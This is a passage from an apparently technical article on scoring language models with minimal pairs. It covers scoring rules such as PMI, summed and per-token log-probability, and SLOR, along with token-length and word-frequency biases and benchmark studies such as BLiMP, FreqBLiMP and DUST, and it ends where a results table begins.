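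A badly chosen neutral context also makes PMI misleading. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) had models choose from a short menu of descriptions to hint at a hidden pair of objects. Huynh first used a neutral prompt without the menu but rejected it because a description's probability depends on which descriptions the menu lists and how many. The final neutral prompt kept the menu and removed everything about the objects. Summed log-probability, average log-probability per token and PMI still often gave different choices, with agreement as low as 58%. Huynh therefore reported every result under all three scoring rules and marked those that held under only one.

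The choice of scoring rule can even determine whether two models seem to differ. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, point out that a measurement error can create or reverse a difference between two models only if the error is not the same for both, though a shared error can still shrink a difference. They tested quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, on a task of choosing between a correct answer and an invented one. On the same 2,000 questions, quantizing one small model to four bits raised its accuracy by 9.8 points when they averaged log-probabilities over tokens and by 0.8 points when they summed them, but lowered it by 13.6 points when the model chose a lettered option instead.

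Researchers often use a different scoring rule for each benchmark. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), for example, reports raw log-probability for BLiMP, scores per character for HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, and PMI for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. This matches the pattern in Holtzman and colleagues' results. But a researcher who picks the rule that gives the highest accuracy on the test items will overstate what the model can do, so researchers should choose the rule before they see the results.

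### Two readings of an ambiguous sentence

DUST's second experiment uses continuations to test how models interpret underspecified sentences, without mentioning underspecification in the prompt. Wildenburg and colleagues took the sentences a program had generated from templates, such as "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope". For each one, they wrote two continuations (here, "Andrei had a telescope" and "Danny had a telescope") and two specified versions of the sentence, each compatible with only one continuation.

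They joined sentence and continuation in three ways: with nothing between them, with "That is," and with the template "Therefore, it is more likely that [one continuation] than [the other]". They expected a model to give the two continuations similar perplexities after the ambiguous sentence and clearly different ones after a specified sentence. To test this, they took the absolute difference between the two perplexities, which doesn't show which one was lower. For the specified sentences, they also counted how often the correct continuation had the lower perplexity.

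None of the models, which dated from 2019 to 2023, had significantly larger differences after specified sentences than after ambiguous ones. Accuracy on the specified sentences was also poor, but it varied with the connector. With no connector, only the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was significantly above chance. Adding "that is" improved accuracy, but there was no clear ranking of the models. Accuracy was highest with the longest connector, and the models again ranked as they had with the labelled prompts, with newer models ahead and Mistral significantly better than the rest.

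Wildenburg and colleagues suggest that the models may settle on one reading of an ambiguous sentence, fail to settle on one for a specified sentence, or do some of both. They attribute the connector's effect to the continuations, which are more like conclusions than text that would naturally come next. People seldom follow a sentence immediately with a restatement of part of it, such as "Danny had a telescope", but a phrase like "That is" makes the restatement more natural.

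The longest connector also puts both continuations in each version, in opposite orders, so the comparison is closer to a labelled prompt than to the other two conditions. A general preference for the name "Danny" over "Andrei" directly affects the first two conditions but largely cancels in the third, where both versions contain both names. The better results could therefore come from the explicit wording, this cancellation, or both.

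### What the null result can hide

The absolute difference can miss a real effect of the specified sentence. Let B be the model's preference for the Danny continuation after the ambiguous sentence, in nats. Suppose a specified sentence moves the preference by E towards the reading it states. After the sentence that gives Danny the telescope the preference is B + E, and after the one that gives it to Andrei it is B − E. With B = 1.5 and E = 1, the results are:

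| Sentence | Preference for "Danny had a telescope" | Absolute difference | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +1.5 | 1.5 | either reading fits |
| Danny has the telescope | +2.5 | 2.5 | yes |
| Andrei has the telescope | +0.5 | 0.5 | no |

The average absolute difference after the two specified sentences is 1.5, the same as after the ambiguous one, and accuracy is 50%, even though each specified sentence moved the preference by 1 nat in the right direction. This happens whenever B is larger than E. The null result and the poor accuracy may therefore have the same cause, which is that specifying the sentence was rarely enough to reverse the model's preference for one continuation. Neither result measures whether specifying the sentence had any influence. Half the difference between the preferences after the two specified sentences is E: (2.5 − 0.5)/2 = 1.

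Wildenburg and colleagues recognize that ambiguous sentences may have a default reading, and they expect its effects to cancel because they test both readings. The effects cancel in signed differences, but taking absolute values first prevents this.

Because perplexity is an exponential, the raw gap between two perplexities depends on their scale. The gap between 40 and 60 is larger than the gap between 10 and 16, but on the log scale it is smaller, at 0.41 nats per token against 0.47. Anything that makes the whole text more predictable will therefore shrink the raw gap, even if the model's preference is just as strong. The gaps vary widely in an example published by Wildenburg and colleagues, which compares the ambiguous sentence "Andrei looked at Danny holding a yellow bag" with a specified version that has "while holding". The table gives the absolute differences in perplexity.

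| Connector | Sentence | OPT-13B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ambiguous | 20.49 | 2.26 | 48.51 |
| None | Specified | 13.77 | 2.74 | 32.61 |
| "That is" | Ambiguous | 5.07 | 2.42 | 12.81 |
| "That is" | Specified | 6.03 | 5.54 | 13.32 |
| "it is more likely that" | Ambiguous | 1.47 | 0.68 | 2.91 |
| "it is more likely that" | Specified | 1.34 | 0.23 | 5.84 |

The specified sentence has the larger gap in five of the nine comparisons. Without a connector, Mistral's gaps are 12 to 21 times the size of Llama 2's. Adding a connector shrinks Mistral's gaps to a fraction of their size. Whether a 16-point difference is a large or small effect can depend on the row.

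Even on a better scale, the lack of a significant difference would not show that the two conditions are equal. There may have been too few sentences, or too much variation in the differences, to detect a real effect. Huynh describes a similar result, in which 8 of 21 combinations of model and scoring rule were indistinguishable from random choice but not shown to be equal to it, because the uncertainty with 125 items was about ±0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. To support a claim of equality, a researcher has to decide beforehand which differences are small enough to ignore, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range.

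For an ambiguous sentence, the model's preference should be compared with the proportion of people who choose each reading, not with an even split, because people have default readings too. Wildenburg and colleagues cite evidence that readers may take a pronoun to refer to the first person mentioned, and that they sometimes leave an ambiguity unresolved when nothing depends on it. If 80% of readers assume that Danny has the telescope, a model that has learned how people use the sentence should also favor that reading.

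### Surface features

Wildenburg and colleagues also tested whether simple properties of the sentences predicted when a model would choose the correct continuation. They fitted a logistic regression on sentence length, average word length, word frequency, the age at which people typically learn the words, and the words' concreteness. They report that only concreteness had a significant effect. Its coefficient, averaged over the models, was 1.76 (p = 0.026), so one more point of average concreteness multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about six. They consider this plausible because people also associate concrete language with being specific.

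The evidence is weak, though. With five properties under test, a p-value of 0.026 would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The statistics for sentence length are also inconsistent. The 95% interval, from −0.28 to −0.03, excludes zero, which normally implies a p-value below 0.05, but the reported p-value is 0.21. This is probably because the researchers averaged each statistic over the models separately, and an average of p-values is not a valid p-value. So length may matter as well. The table's caption also defines the outcome as the correct continuation having the *higher* perplexity, which would reverse the direction of every effect. The caption is probably a mistake, since the text treats the outcome as correctness.

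### Accuracy and margin

Accuracy records only whether the correct continuation was more probable than the incorrect one. The margin, the log-probability of the correct continuation minus that of the incorrect one, also records the size of the difference. In the example of Maya's glass, the raw margins were +8.0 and −0.6. Accuracy counts these as one success and one failure, although the failure was narrow. Researchers can convert a margin m into the probability of the correct continuation given that one of the two must occur, which is 1/(1 + exp(−m)). For these two margins, the probabilities are 0.9997 and 0.35. Unlike an average of margins, an average of these probabilities cannot be dominated by one extreme item.

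The difference matters most when comparing models that are still near chance. A model whose margin on an item rises from −5 to −1 during training has learned something, but its accuracy on that item stays at zero. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (October 2026), Qian, Samuel and colleagues tested which scoring methods best reveal such progress. They evaluated 26 models with 2 billion parameters at 11 points during training. The models differed only in their training text, which was Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish.

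No independent ranking of the models was available, so Qian and colleagues judged each evaluation setup by three criteria. Scores should rise as training continues, the best model should score well above chance relative to the noise, and the ranking of the models should be stable from one checkpoint to the next. They then compared pairs of setups that differed in only one choice and counted how often each option did better.

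- **Metric.** The probability of the correct answer, without comparison to the other options, won 93% of its comparisons. Accuracy won 6%.
- **Normalization.** Scores per character won 55%, a small advantage over raw log-probability and PMI. PMI did best at separating models from chance but worst at showing steady progress.
- **Prompts.** A single prompt won only 37%, so several prompts were better. Whether to average over prompts or take the best one made little difference overall.

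PMI may have performed poorly because Qian and colleagues used an empty text as the neutral context, a baseline that Holtzman and colleagues had found unreliable. The clearer separation from chance when taking the best prompt is also partly an artifact. As Qian and colleagues point out, the maximum of several noisy scores is higher than their average even for a model that is guessing.

The success of answer probability should also be interpreted with care. Suppose that early in training a model gives the correct continuation a probability of 0.02 and the incorrect one 0.01. Later it gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The answer probability has doubled, but the incorrect continuation is now more probable than the correct one. Any model that becomes better at predicting ordinary text will tend to give fluent answers a higher probability, whether or not it gets better at distinguishing correct answers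 from incorrect ones. Steady improvement during training is therefore weak evidence that a metric measures the intended ability. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their three properties do not guarantee validity.

Their most striking example compares two setups on six Norwegian models. One scored answer texts by raw log-probability and reported accuracy. The other had models choose a lettered option, scored the options per character, and reported answer probability. The setups also rescaled and averaged the tasks differently. The resulting rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.6, where 1 means the same order and −1 a complete reversal. With no ties, this means the setups ordered 12 of the 15 pairs of models differently. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 web collection came first in one ranking and last in the other.

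The setups differ in five choices, so the example does not show which of them caused the reversal. The first setup uses accuracy and the second uses lettered answers, both of which the study found uninformative for small models, so a developer who followed its advice would use neither setup. The example does show that two defensible setups can lead to opposite decisions about training data.

Some of these recommendations held less strongly for three larger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy won 37% of its comparisons, up from 6%, while answer probability won 63%, down from 93%. Accuracy is more informative when a model gets many items right. Three models are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in architecture and training, and Qian and colleagues treat the change as suggestive.

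### From two continuations to a scale

*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) applies the comparison to ordered scales with more than two possible answers, such as rating from 1 to 5 how metaphorical a sentence is. The prompt describes the task and stops just before the answer. Katz then measures the surprisal of each digit. The digit with the lowest surprisal is the model's rating, and the surprisals together form a curve over the scale.

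To measure uncertainty, Katz rescales the probabilities of the digits to add up to one and computes their entropy, which is the average surprisal under that distribution. If the five digits have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.15, the entropy is 1.33 nats, close to the maximum of 1.61 for five equally likely digits. If the fourth digit has a probability of 0.95 and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.27. Entropy does not depend on the order of the scale, so a model split evenly between the opposite ratings 1 and 5 has the same entropy as one split evenly between the adjacent ratings 3 and 4. The standard deviation of the ratings would differ between the two.

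Katz tested four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For the statement "Students who study more tend to get better grades", which describes a correlation, the curves were usually lowest in the middle of a scale for causal content. In a test closer to minimal pairs, Katz wrote 30 pairs of sentences that shared a phrase, used figuratively in one and literally in the other, such as "The words hung in the air between them" and "The banner hung in the air between them". A model passed if it rated the figurative sentence as more metaphorical.

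The 14-billion-parameter base model passed 95% of the pairs with a five-point scale and 70% with a nine-point one. The version trained to follow instructions passed about 67% and 68%, respectively. Katz compares these rates with a chance level of 50%, but a tie counts as a failure, so a model choosing ratings at random would pass 40% of the time on five points and 44% on nine. With only 30 pairs, each pair accounts for more than three percentage points. Still, the base model's drop of 25 percentage points on the same sentences suggests that the format of the scale can matter as much as the sentences.

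One reason may be that models favor some digits or words regardless of the question. In early trials with a yes/no scale, Katz found that "No" always had the lower surprisal, even when "Yes" seemed correct. Low entropy does not rule out this problem. The smallest model confidently gave a software bug the lowest rating for technological content. The method also works cleanly only when every answer is a single token, which is why Katz ended the scale at 9. The PMI correction would carry over directly, by subtracting each digit's log-probability after the same prompt with the tested statement removed or replaced by a neutral one. Katz did not apply this correction, so some of the ratings may reflect the model's preference for certain digits rather than the content of the sentences.

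## Sentence length, tokenization and word frequency

The two sentences of a BLiMP pair have the same number of words, but models score tokens, and tokenizers split uncommon words into more pieces than common ones. If the acceptable sentence contains the uncommon word, its total log-probability can be lower than the unacceptable sentence's, even when the error lowers the unacceptable sentence's probability.

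### Equal words, unequal tokens

Ueda, Mita and colleagues (2024), in *Token-length Bias in Minimal-pair Paradigm Datasets*, give the example of "That ice vaporized" and "That ice resembles". Only the first is acceptable, because "resembles" needs an object. The table shows the log-probability of each token. The columns add up to 0.1 more than the totals because of rounding.

| Token | "That ice vaporized." | "That ice resembles." |
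|---|---|---|
| That | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| ice | −10.1 | −10.1 |
| Verb | −9.8 (vapor), −5.3 (ized) | −10.6 |
| Full stop | −4.9 | −7.9 |
| Whole sentence | −36.0 | −34.5 |

The missing object does affect the model's predictions, since a full stop has 3 nats more surprisal after "resembles" than after "vaporized". But "vaporized" itself has a surprisal of 15.1 nats and "resembles" only 10.6, and this 4.5-nat difference outweighs the penalty for the error.

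Splitting a word into several tokens does not in itself lower its probability. By the chain rule, the probability of "vapor" times the probability of "ized" after it is the probability of the whole word, and a well-trained model with a single token for "vaporized" should assign it about the same probability. Tokenizers mostly give single tokens to common strings, so the number of tokens in a word is a rough measure of its rarity. What Ueda and colleagues call token-length bias is therefore probably largely a penalty for rare words.

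To measure it, they sorted the sentence pairs in three English benchmarks by whether the acceptable sentence had more tokens than the unacceptable one, fewer, or the same number. The benchmarks were BLiMP, with 31,000 pairs that they regenerated using a corrected vocabulary; CrowS-Pairs, which tests for social stereotypes; and COMPS, which tests whether a model knows the properties of things, such as that a sock absorbs sweat. With GPT-2's tokenizer, the token counts differed in 28% of the BLiMP pairs, 34% of CrowS-Pairs and 53% of COMPS.

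The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model, on parts of these benchmarks. For CrowS-Pairs, "acceptable" means only that the test counts the sentence as correct.

| Pairs | Equal token counts | Acceptable sentence longer | Acceptable sentence shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP: living agent in a passive | 73.6% | 32.7% | 95.7% |
| BLiMP: verbs that can drop their object | 59.0% | 15.2% | 82.3% |
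| BLiMP: regular subject-verb agreement | 97.4% | 95.1% | 97.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs: stereotypes | 60.7% | 27.7% | 89.3% |
| COMPS: basic properties | 66.3% | 49.9% | 81.8% |

An example of the first kind is "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" compared with the same sentence ending in "some picture". Agreement pairs are hardly affected, probably because an agreement error adds many more nats than an extra token does. Pairs with smaller margins are more easily affected. Accuracy fell most when the acceptable sentence was more than two tokens longer than the unacceptable one.

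The bias also depends on the model. Ueda and colleagues tested three masked models, which predict each token from the words on both sides of it. BERT and ELECTRA showed much the same pattern as GPT-2, but RoBERTa scored 75.9%, 69.5% and 75.0% on the passive pairs. Ueda and colleagues could not explain why it differed. A comparison between two models can therefore partly reflect their tokenizers.

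### Why dividing by length does not repair it

The obvious remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens n, which gives the same ranking as perplexity. In the example, the average is −7.2 for "That ice vaporized" and −8.6 for "That ice resembles", so the acceptable sentence now scores higher.

Dividing by the number of tokens can also fail when the incorrect sentence contains the split word. Suppose a correct sentence has four tokens and a total surprisal of 32 nats, an average of 8. In the incorrect sentence, one word is split into two tokens. The second token adds 5 nats and the error adds another 2, for a total of 39 nats over five tokens. The average is 7.8, so the incorrect sentence scores better per token despite its higher total. An extra token lowers the average whenever its own surprisal is below the average, and the later pieces of a word are often easy to predict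 from the first.

When the sum and the average of token surprisals select different sentences in a pair, the sum always selects the shorter sentence and the average the longer one. Suppose the longer sentence has a total surprisal of S₁ over n₁ tokens and the shorter one S₂ over n₂ tokens. If S₁ < S₂, then S₁/n₁ < S₂/n₂ because n₁ > n₂, so the average selects the longer sentence whenever the sum does. Accuracy under the average is therefore at least as high as under the sum for pairs in which the correct sentence is longer, and at most as high for pairs in which it is shorter.

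Ueda and colleagues also tried a compromise called PenLP, which divides by a quantity that grows more slowly than n:

PenLP = L / ((n + 5)/6)^0.8

With GPT-2, average log-probability rose with the number of tokens and PenLP fell, so neither makes scores comparable across sentence lengths. Accuracy under the average still varied with the difference in token counts between the two sentences. Under PenLP, accuracy was fairly steady on BLiMP and CrowS-Pairs but not on COMPS. The paper concludes that normalization is ineffective for minimal pairs. That is slightly too strong for PenLP, which reduced the bias on two of the three benchmarks, although nobody could have known beforehand which two.

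### Regenerating the pairs

The FairBLiMP dataset avoids differences in token count by changing the sentences. A program creates a pair from a BLiMP template and counts the tokens in each sentence with the tokenizer of every model in the study. If the counts differ for any model, it replaces the differing word in the unacceptable sentence and counts again. It discards the pair after ten failed attempts.

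The regenerated pairs changed some comparisons between models. In a paradigm about verbs used without an object, BERT scored 59.8% and RoBERTa 76.2% on the original pairs, a gap of 16.4 points. On the regenerated pairs they scored 73.3% and 76.4%, a gap of 3.1 points.

But regeneration changes the vocabulary as well as the length. In a paradigm that tests whether a verb's subject is a living thing, GPT-2 scored 81.9% on the original pairs that already had equal token counts and 67.1% on the regenerated pairs. Token counts are equal in both sets, so the 15-point difference must come from the new words. Equal token counts also don't control for frequency, since two single-token words can differ greatly in how common they are.

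Each added model makes suitable pairs harder to find. A study with a different set of models needs a different dataset, so results from separate studies cannot be compared directly. The method also requires templates, which benchmarks of natural sentences do not have.

### Sums and averages fail on different pairs

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026) shows that the choice of score affects results for models that have not learned a grammatical rule. To test influence functions, which estimate which training examples contributed most to a model's prediction, the researchers trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained a second set after removing the sentences that contained a given grammatical construction. They needed to find the minimal pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and which pairs met that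 test depended on the score.

| Construction and training size | Full model, summed | Full model, per token | Filtered model, summed | Filtered model, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives, 5.6 billion tokens | 75.0% | 62.1% | 49.9% | 49.6% |
| Polarity items, 5.6 billion tokens | 86.0% | 99.0% | 54.0% | 91.0% |
| Polarity items, 68 million tokens | 34.0% | 81.0% | 18.0% | 75.0% |

Polarity items are words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation. In the pair "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore", the word "not" makes the acceptable sentence longer, which lowers its summed log-probability but tends to raise its per-token average. The smallest filtered model had seen almost no examples of the rule, yet on the same 100 pairs it scored 18% by the sum and 75% by the average. Neither figure is a good measure of its grammatical knowledge. Anyone who saw only the per-token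 score would take the large filtered model's 91% as mastery of the rule.

Summed scores are misleading for reflexives. The tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens and keeps the other reflexives whole, so in a pair such as "The girl hurt herself" and "The girl hurt himself", the correct sentence scores higher partly because it has fewer tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that the summed score overstated how many of these pairs the model had learned.

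The choice between summed and average scores affected the rest of the study. Under the summed score, 354 reflexive pairs qualified as learned from the removed sentences, compared with 222 under the average. For polarity items, the numbers were 33 and 8. With the most consistent of the three influence methods, switching from sums to averages raised the share of the ten most influential training sentences that contained the construction from 30% to 46% for reflexives and lowered it from 51% to 28% for polarity items. The order of the three methods stayed the same, and Sindlinger and colleagues kept the summed score because the benchmarks use it. For their other two constructions, the two scores gave identical accuracies in every model.

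### Deleting a word or swapping it

*BLiMPPI* contains a more direct test of length on larger and newer models. Some of its incorrect sentences lack the word that permits the polarity item, as in "It suddenly did seem to matter anymore", where "not" is deleted. Others replace that word with one that does not permit the item, as in "I had easily ever spoken to him before", where "easily" replaces "hardly". Deletion shortens the sentence, while a swap leaves its length about the same. Seven languages have pairs of both kinds, 939 with swaps and 1,835 with deletions.

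| Models | Accuracy, swapped | Accuracy, deleted | Mean margin, swapped | Mean margin, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 multilingual models | 93.1% | 90.8% | 8.69 | 6.59 |
| 2 small monolingual models | 82.5% | 82.4% | 3.96 | 3.27 |
| 5-gram baseline | 71.6% | 60.0% | 1.21 | 0.57 |

*BLiMPPI* concludes that the difference in length does not distort results for transformer models, arguing that a length effect would make deletion pairs systematically easier. But if shorter sentences score higher, deletion raises the incorrect sentence's score and makes the pair harder, not easier. Deletion pairs were harder for 12 of the 14 transformer models, by up to 6 points.

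The prediction would be right for scores averaged over tokens. *BLiMPPI* describes its measure both as perplexity and as probability, and the two can rank sentences of different lengths differently. The margins of 6 to 9 nats are too large for per-token averages of ordinary sentences, so the scores were most likely summed over tokens. If so, the results fit a modest length effect but do not prove one. Swapping can also produce an incorrect sentence that is odd in meaning and so easy to reject, a possibility *BLiMPPI* raises. An effect of about two points is tolerable for models that score above 90%, but it could determine which of two models scores higher when they are a point apart.

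### Correcting for word frequency

If rare words are the underlying problem, a score could correct for them directly. The best-known correction is SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, which Lau, Clark and Lappin used in 2017 to predict how acceptable people find sentences. It compares the log-probability L of a sentence with U, the sum of the log-probabilities its tokens would have if each occurred independently at its overall frequency in a corpus:

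SLOR = (L − U) / n

Subtracting U resembles the PMI correction for continuations, but uses word frequency instead of a neutral context as the baseline. SLOR assumes that each nat of rarity lowers the model's log-probability by exactly one nat, and that the remainder grows in proportion to sentence length. The first assumption is doubtful for a good language model, because context can make a rare word predictable.

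Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced these fixed assumptions with two numbers learned from human ratings:

score = (L − βU + γ) / n

β sets how strongly to correct for frequency, and γ adjusts for length. With β = 1 and γ = 0 the formula is SLOR, and with both at zero it is the average log-probability. In two model families, Pythia and OPT, the formula with learned values of β and γ predicted human ratings better than SLOR, which corrected too much for both length and frequency. Every model needed some correction for frequency, but larger models needed less. Tjuatja and colleagues attribute this to larger models' better predictions of rare words in context.

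The danger of correcting too much is easy to see when both sentences have the same number of tokens. In that case γ cancels, and the sign of the comparison depends on ΔL − βΔU, where Δ is the correct sentence's value minus the incorrect one's. Suppose that, in an invented model, correct grammar adds 1 nat to a sentence's log probability and each nat of word rarity lowers it by half a nat. The table shows the result for two pairs whose differing words are 4 nats apart in log frequency.

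| Pair | ΔL (β = 0) | ΔL − 0.5ΔU | ΔL − ΔU (SLOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer word in the correct sentence | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Rarer word in the incorrect sentence | +3 | +1 | −1 |

The plain sum gets the first pair wrong and SLOR gets the second wrong. Only the middle value of β isolates the effect of grammar.

The learned correction assumes that one β suits every sentence, and it needs human ratings of sentences like those in the test. Because β is fitted to human judgments, a researcher measuring how well a model agrees with people should fit it on one set of sentences and test it on another. A β fitted to ratings of single sentences may not be the best value for minimal pairs.

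SLOR can also reintroduce the tokenizer's influence. Suppose "ized" has a log-probability of −10 based on its overall frequency, and the model assigns it −5.3 after "vapor". SLOR then counts 4.7 nats in the sentence's favor for this piece, although the gain reflects only how often "ized" follows "vapor". Sentences with more split words gain more in this way, whether or not they are grammatical. Computing U from whole-word frequencies avoids the problem.

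### Rare words in every pair

BLiMP mostly uses common words, so a good score there might not carry over to rarer vocabulary. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) regenerates all 67 BLiMP paradigms with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands, with 67,000 sentence pairs in each band. Words in the common band occur about 3 to 300 times per million words of text, those in the rare band about 0.25 to 1.6 times, and those in the very rare band about 0.016 to 0.16 times. Unlike Ueda and colleagues, White and Arase changed the frequency of the words in both sentences of a pair together.

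In all seven base models, sentence probability fell steadily as the words became rarer. From the most common words to the rarest, the log-probability of the grammatical sentences fell by an average of 2.58 nats per word, or about 20 nats for an eight-word sentence. The average margin between the two sentences of a pair barely changed, from 2.70 nats in the common band to 2.62 in the very rare one. Hu and colleagues' framework predicts a stable margin, because a rarer message lowers both probabilities by the same factor. Accuracy, measured by summed log-probability, fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points.

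| Base model | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% |

Six of the seven models also scored lower on the new common-word pairs than on the original BLiMP, with a median drop of 1.6 points. Regenerating the benchmark therefore lowered accuracy about as much as replacing common words with very rare ones.

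The models did not rely on familiar word combinations either. White and Arase extracted grammatically linked word pairs, such as a verb and its object, and looked them up in a large corpus of American English. The share of pairs missing from the corpus rose from 18% in the common band to 86% in the very rare one, while average accuracy fell by 1.5 points. This agrees with the evidence from n-gram baselines that large models do more than recall short word sequences.

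The average hides large changes in opposite directions. The table gives three paradigms, with accuracies averaged over six base models.

| What the model must get right | Pair with very rare words | Accuracy with common words | Change with very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which verbs allow a passive | "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" against "… were lolled by the gasman" | 79.9% | −14.1 points |
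| Who "herself" refers to | "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself" against "A bhikkhuni imagines every songster edifies herself" | 65.3% | −9.9 points |
| Agreement across a relative clause | "This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has whopped some galangals" against "… have whopped some galangals" | 65.5% | +9.1 points |

The first two depend on facts about particular words, such as that "lug" takes an object and "loll" does not, or that a bhikkhuni, a Buddhist nun, is female. A model has few chances to learn such facts about words it has seldom seen. Agreement depends on endings and function words that are the same whatever the vocabulary, so a model can apply the rule even to rare words.

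That explains why agreement held steady, but not why it improved. White and Arase attribute the improvement to the loss of misleading word combinations. One of their common-word pairs begins "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants" and continues with "has" or "have". The subject is "lieutenant", so "has" is right, but "sergeants have" is a familiar sequence and raises the probability of the wrong verb. "Zombis have" is much less familiar and raises it less. All seven models were more accurate on these sentences with very rare words than with common ones. The median drop caused by the distracting noun shrank from 24.3 points to 17.1, which is still considerable.

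People also struggle with rare words. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs, mostly from paradigms in which the models' accuracy had declined. In those paradigms, when they made a choice, they chose the intended sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. They could not decide on 15.6% of pairs with common words and 32.5% with very rare ones. For more than half of the undecided pairs with very rare words, they gave unknown vocabulary as the reason. Some of the models' decline is therefore due to unclear sentences.

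The manipulation was also incomplete because some constructions allow only a few verbs or adjectives. When too few were rare enough, the program used the available words closest in frequency. In four such paradigms, the acceptable sentences in the very rare band had no key words that were actually that rare. White and Arase treat those results with caution.

### The length-matched check

Sentences with rarer words have more tokens. Sentences in the common and very rare bands both average about eight words, but those in the common band average 9.7 tokens and those in the very rare band average 14.0. To test whether the extra tokens explain the fall in accuracy, White and Arase matched pairs from the two bands one to one within each model and paradigm, allowing their average sentence lengths to differ by at most one token.

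The decline was larger after matching, averaging 2.4 points instead of 1.5 and ranging from 1.1 to 3.4 across the models. When the counts had to be exactly equal, it averaged 2.7 points. Length therefore does not explain the decline, although matching kept only a third of the pairs, and exact matching a fifth. Matching also tends to compare longer sentences of common words with shorter sentences of rare ones, so the matched groups differ in more than frequency.

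The check covers differences in length across bands but not within a pair. In a pair of very rare words, one verb may be split into two tokens and the other into four, even if the pair's average length matches that of a common-word pair. The bias that Ueda and colleagues found could still raise accuracy on some of these pairs and lower it on others.

### A procedure

Before scoring, a researcher should tokenize both sentences of every pair with the tokenizer of each model in the study. The researcher should count tokens in the complete sentence, because a tokenizer may split a word differently at the start of a text than after a space. Where templates allow, the researcher can replace the differing word, choosing replacements of similar frequency, until both sentences have the same number of tokens under every tokenizer. Labelled prompts need this step less, because the matched and mismatched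 versions contain the same two sentences.

With natural sentences, or many models, the two sentences in some pairs will still differ in token count. Accuracy on these pairs belongs in separate columns for those where the correct sentence is longer and those where it is shorter, with the number of pairs in each. When comparing models, it is safest to use only pairs with equal token counts under every model's tokenizer, since otherwise each model is tested on a different set.

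Reports should include both summed and per-token scores. Both rank the two sentences the same way whenever a pair has equal token counts, so only pairs with unequal counts need separate columns. The results below are invented and cover 1,000 pairs.

| Pairs | Number | Accuracy, summed | Accuracy, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal token counts | 700 | 90% | 90% |
| Correct sentence longer | 150 | 60% | 85% |
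| Correct sentence shorter | 150 | 97% | 80% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 86.6% | 87.8% |

The choice of score matters, even though the two biases nearly cancel and leave the overall accuracies close. The scores disagree on a quarter of the pairs with a longer correct sentence, and the result on that quarter depends on the score rather than on the model. A model with a different tokenizer would have different numbers of pairs in the two rows for unequal lengths, so its overall accuracy could be several points higher or lower even if it had learned the same things.

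## Whether the words that differ explain the difference

Even when two texts have equal token counts and equally common words, a model can pass the comparison because of tokens unrelated to the contrast. A whole-text score cannot show this because it adds up every token. In March 2026, Prins and colleagues proposed a test that traces the difference between two labelled prompts to individual tokens.

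The researchers worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to accept an explanation because it fits what one already believes. Giovanni Cinà, one of the researchers, illustrates it with software that highlights the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. If the highlighted pixels cover a meerkat's head, a viewer may conclude that the classifier has a concept of heads, which the picture does not establish. To avoid this, they specify in advance what a model should do and then test whether it does so. A model that understands the difference between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences should assign the pivotal tokens a higher perplexity in the mismatched prompt than in the matched one.

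### Dividing the difference among tokens

The perplexity of a single token is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Prins and colleagues record this number for every token in both prompts, then pair each token with its counterpart in the other prompt, where the same sentence appears in a different place. They add up the absolute differences between the paired values to get the total difference.

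The table gives invented values for a six-token prompt, counting each label as one token. The matched prompt is "Grammatical: She runs Ungrammatical: She run", and the mismatched prompt swaps the two sentences.

| Token | Perplexity, matched | Perplexity, mismatched | Absolute difference | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical: | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| She (before "runs") | 20 | 2 | 18 | 9% |
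| runs | 40 | 100 | 60 | 30% |
| Ungrammatical: | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2% |
| She (before "run") | 2 | 20 | 18 | 9% |
| run | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Total | | | 200 | 100% |

The pivotal tokens are "runs" and "run". The plain proportion is their combined share of the total, (60 + 100)/200 = 0.80. The normalized proportion is the average share of a pivotal token minus the median share of all tokens, which is subtracted to allow for the fluctuation that any token shows. The average is (0.30 + 0.50)/2 = 0.40 and the median is 0.09, so the normalized proportion is 0.31.

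### Results on four tasks

Besides the nonsense-word control, Prins and colleagues ran four tasks on the same four small base models, with the same eight prompt variants per pair.

| Task | Pairs | Labels | Changed words in one example |
|---|---|---|---|
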